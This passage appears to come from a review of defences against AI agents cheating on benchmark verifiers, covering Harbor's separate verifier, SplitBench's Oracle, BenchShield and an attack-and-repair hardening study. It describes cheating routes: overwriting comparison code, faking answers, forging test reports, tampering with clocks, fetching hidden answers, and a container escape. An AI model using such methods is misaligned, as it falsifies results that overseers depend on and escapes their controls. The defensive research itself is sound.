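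Harbor (2026) introduced its separate verifier in May. A task's author lists the files that the verifier needs, such as a single answer file, and Harbor copies only those into a second sandbox. Authors have to opt in, and the verifier cannot examine a process that was running in the first sandbox. The interface is narrow when the list contains one data file, but if the list contains a whole project that the tests import, the agent's code again runs in the same process as the tests.

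The Rewardkit Worker addresses that second case. Harbor's *Reward Kit* is a package for writing verifiers, in which each check is either a Python function or a judgment by a model. Harbor added the Worker in October 2026, after an audit of Terminal-Bench's verifiers. A verifier can use it to run submitted code under an account with few permissions. Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt the Worker, which, according to Houlamy and colleagues, starts from the same principle as SplitBench, that submitted code should not report its own result.

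The Worker leaves more to the author. A verifier that accepts the submitted program's exit code as proof of success is as easy to fool as before, as Harbor's design document notes. The expected answers stay in the container where the submitted code runs, protected only by file permissions, and all of a task's test cases share that container. However, authors can add the Worker to an existing verifier one check at a time, whereas SplitBench requires a new adapter and Oracle for each task. A small team maintaining a benchmark with hundreds of tasks may therefore be more likely to adopt the Worker.

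Houlamy and colleagues name two other benchmarks that compare results outside the container: MirrorCode, where agents rebuild a program from its behaviour, and the hardened version of the Reward Hacking Benchmark. Both grade only their own tasks, while SplitBench can use tasks from other benchmarks.

### What a separate verifier achieves by itself

A separate verifier takes much less work than a full conversion, so it matters how much the verifier achieves on its own. The results of two studies from autumn 2026 appear to contradict each other on this.

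In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) examined 419 episodes of cheating on 178 tasks and worked out which episodes each of six protections would have made impossible. They sorted the weaknesses by seven conditions that a trustworthy score has to meet. The first four are that the agent cannot see hidden material, cannot change what belongs to the grader, can submit work only through declared files, and cannot supply the score itself. For each of these four conditions, a separate verifier would have closed the routes to cheating on 82% to 95% of the exposed tasks.

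The other protections did less. Hiding the verifier's files until grading achieved most of the benefit for the first condition, and an account with fewer permissions removed about half of the exposure for the first two conditions. Filtering system calls and blocking the network each removed about 2%. Both are important for protecting the host, but most of the cheating in the sample happened inside the environment the agent was given.

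No protection helped with two of the conditions: a crash, a timeout or a malformed output must not count as a pass, and the tests must capture what the task really asks. SplitBench meets the first condition because its rules treat errors as failures. The second is the problem of weak tests again.

In some episodes, the verifier ran the agent's code by loading a pickle or similar file, as in Incident-Arena. The annotators had no category for this, and it accounted for about a fifth of the cases they could not classify. A separate container does not prevent it, because the verifier itself opens the file.

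*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the less encouraging result. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, verifiers got their own sandboxes and then went through several rounds of attack and repair. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded at each stage on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 | Original | Separate verifier | After attack and repair |
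|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with hints from published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack after reading the verifier | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation alone stopped most attacks based on known exploits but almost none by an attacker that had read the verifier. This difference explains most of the apparent contradiction between the two studies. Zheng and colleagues examined whether the routes agents had already used would still exist, and found that most would not. Zeng and colleagues let a capable model look for new routes, and it nearly always found one.

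The first two rows are closer to an ordinary evaluation, where the agent usually hasn't seen the verifier. But a model trained against the same verifier thousands of times can learn its weaknesses without reading it.

### Hardening a verifier by attacking it

Zeng and colleagues designed a cycle in which one model attacks the verifier, whose code it can see, and another repairs whatever the attack exploited. The repair can change the tests or shorten the list of files that are passed into the verifier's sandbox. The attacker then tries again on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

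The cycle used a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and the researchers tested the results against stronger ones, which is why the title says "weak-to-strong". Developers have to prepare benchmarks for models that don't exist yet, so it helps that a weaker model can at least reduce a stronger one's success. The weaker attacker needed access to the verifier's code. Without it, the attacker missed so much that Opus 5 still succeeded in 91.2% of its attempts after reading the final verifier.

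One task, a repair to the astronomy library Astropy, shows why one round of attacking and fixing is not enough. The separate verifier at first received the agent's whole project folder, including the tests, so the agent could replace them. The first fix was to accept only one source file from the agent and give the verifier its own tests. The attacker's code then disabled the function that compared the results, and when the fixer wrote a new comparison function, the code overwrote that too. In later attacks, the code made up answers, skipped tests or ended the program early. The final version withstood all three of Opus 5's attempts.

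Several of those rounds dealt with the same underlying fault: the agent's code ran in the process that made the comparison. Moving the comparison into an Oracle would have removed that fault at once, though the attacker could still have made up answers for inputs it recognised.

Each repair also had to let honest work pass. A reviewer checked that the repair hadn't weakened the tests, known correct solutions had to pass again, and a model had to solve the task from scratch. Without these checks, honest attempts by Opus 5 succeeded 71.2% of the time instead of 91.2%. The success rate of attacks made after reading the verifier fell a little further, to 57.5%, but that doesn't justify rejecting a fifth of the honest work that used to pass.

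Comparing the 63.1% with the 25% of fully informed attacks that got past SplitBench does not show how much the Oracle contributed, because the conditions differed too much. SplitBench's figure includes DeepSWE, where weak tests were rare, and SplitBench's attacker could not see the expected answers. Both differences would lower the figure. But the attacker was also a newer model, and nobody had repaired the tests it faced, which would raise the figure. The two methods would also work together, since attack and repair can strengthen the tests that an Oracle applies.

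### What an Oracle cannot judge

SplitBench grades files and the outputs of code, so it cannot yet grade a task whose result is a running service, such as a configured web server. The same problem affects most benchmarks in which an agent operates a desktop or browser, including OSWorld, because their results are often the state of a running system.

Speed targets are excluded too, because submitted code can tamper with any clock in its own environment, as models did in RE-Bench. Zeng and colleagues measured time outside the submitted program's process in KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor code. Opus 5 still cheated successfully in 81.1% of attempts after reading the hardened verifier.

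SplitBench mostly doesn't separate running from judging for regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken older features. A DeepSWE task can have thousands of these tests, and converting each one would take a lot of work. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, the Oracle therefore accepts the original test runner's report on them, which the agent's code can forge. The agent still has to produce correct values for the new feature, but it could break something else in the project and hide the damage. This is a significant gap for a software engineering benchmark, although the original grader has it too.

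An Oracle also cannot determine how the agent arrived at a correct output. Zheng and colleagues describe a task that required matching customer records that belonged together. One agent downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository, converted them to the required format, and got the same full score as an agent that had done the work. Their tool, BenchShield, is designed to detect this. It records activity around the agent during the run, including network connections, and uses models to review the evidence. In a test on 144 runs, it reached a verdict on 126, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. With the model review, it costs $5 to $10 per run, so it is better suited to checking important results than to checking every attempt in training.

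Finally, the Oracle is safe only while the agent's code stays isolated from it. SplitBench uses Docker containers, and the Oracle runs on their host. Houlamy and colleagues note that in the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape a container and gain administrator rights on the host. The same kind of escape would expose SplitBench's answers and let the agent's code write its own verdict. An operator can replace the containers with small virtual machines without changing the rest of the design, which seems worth the extra work for agents with strong hacking skills.
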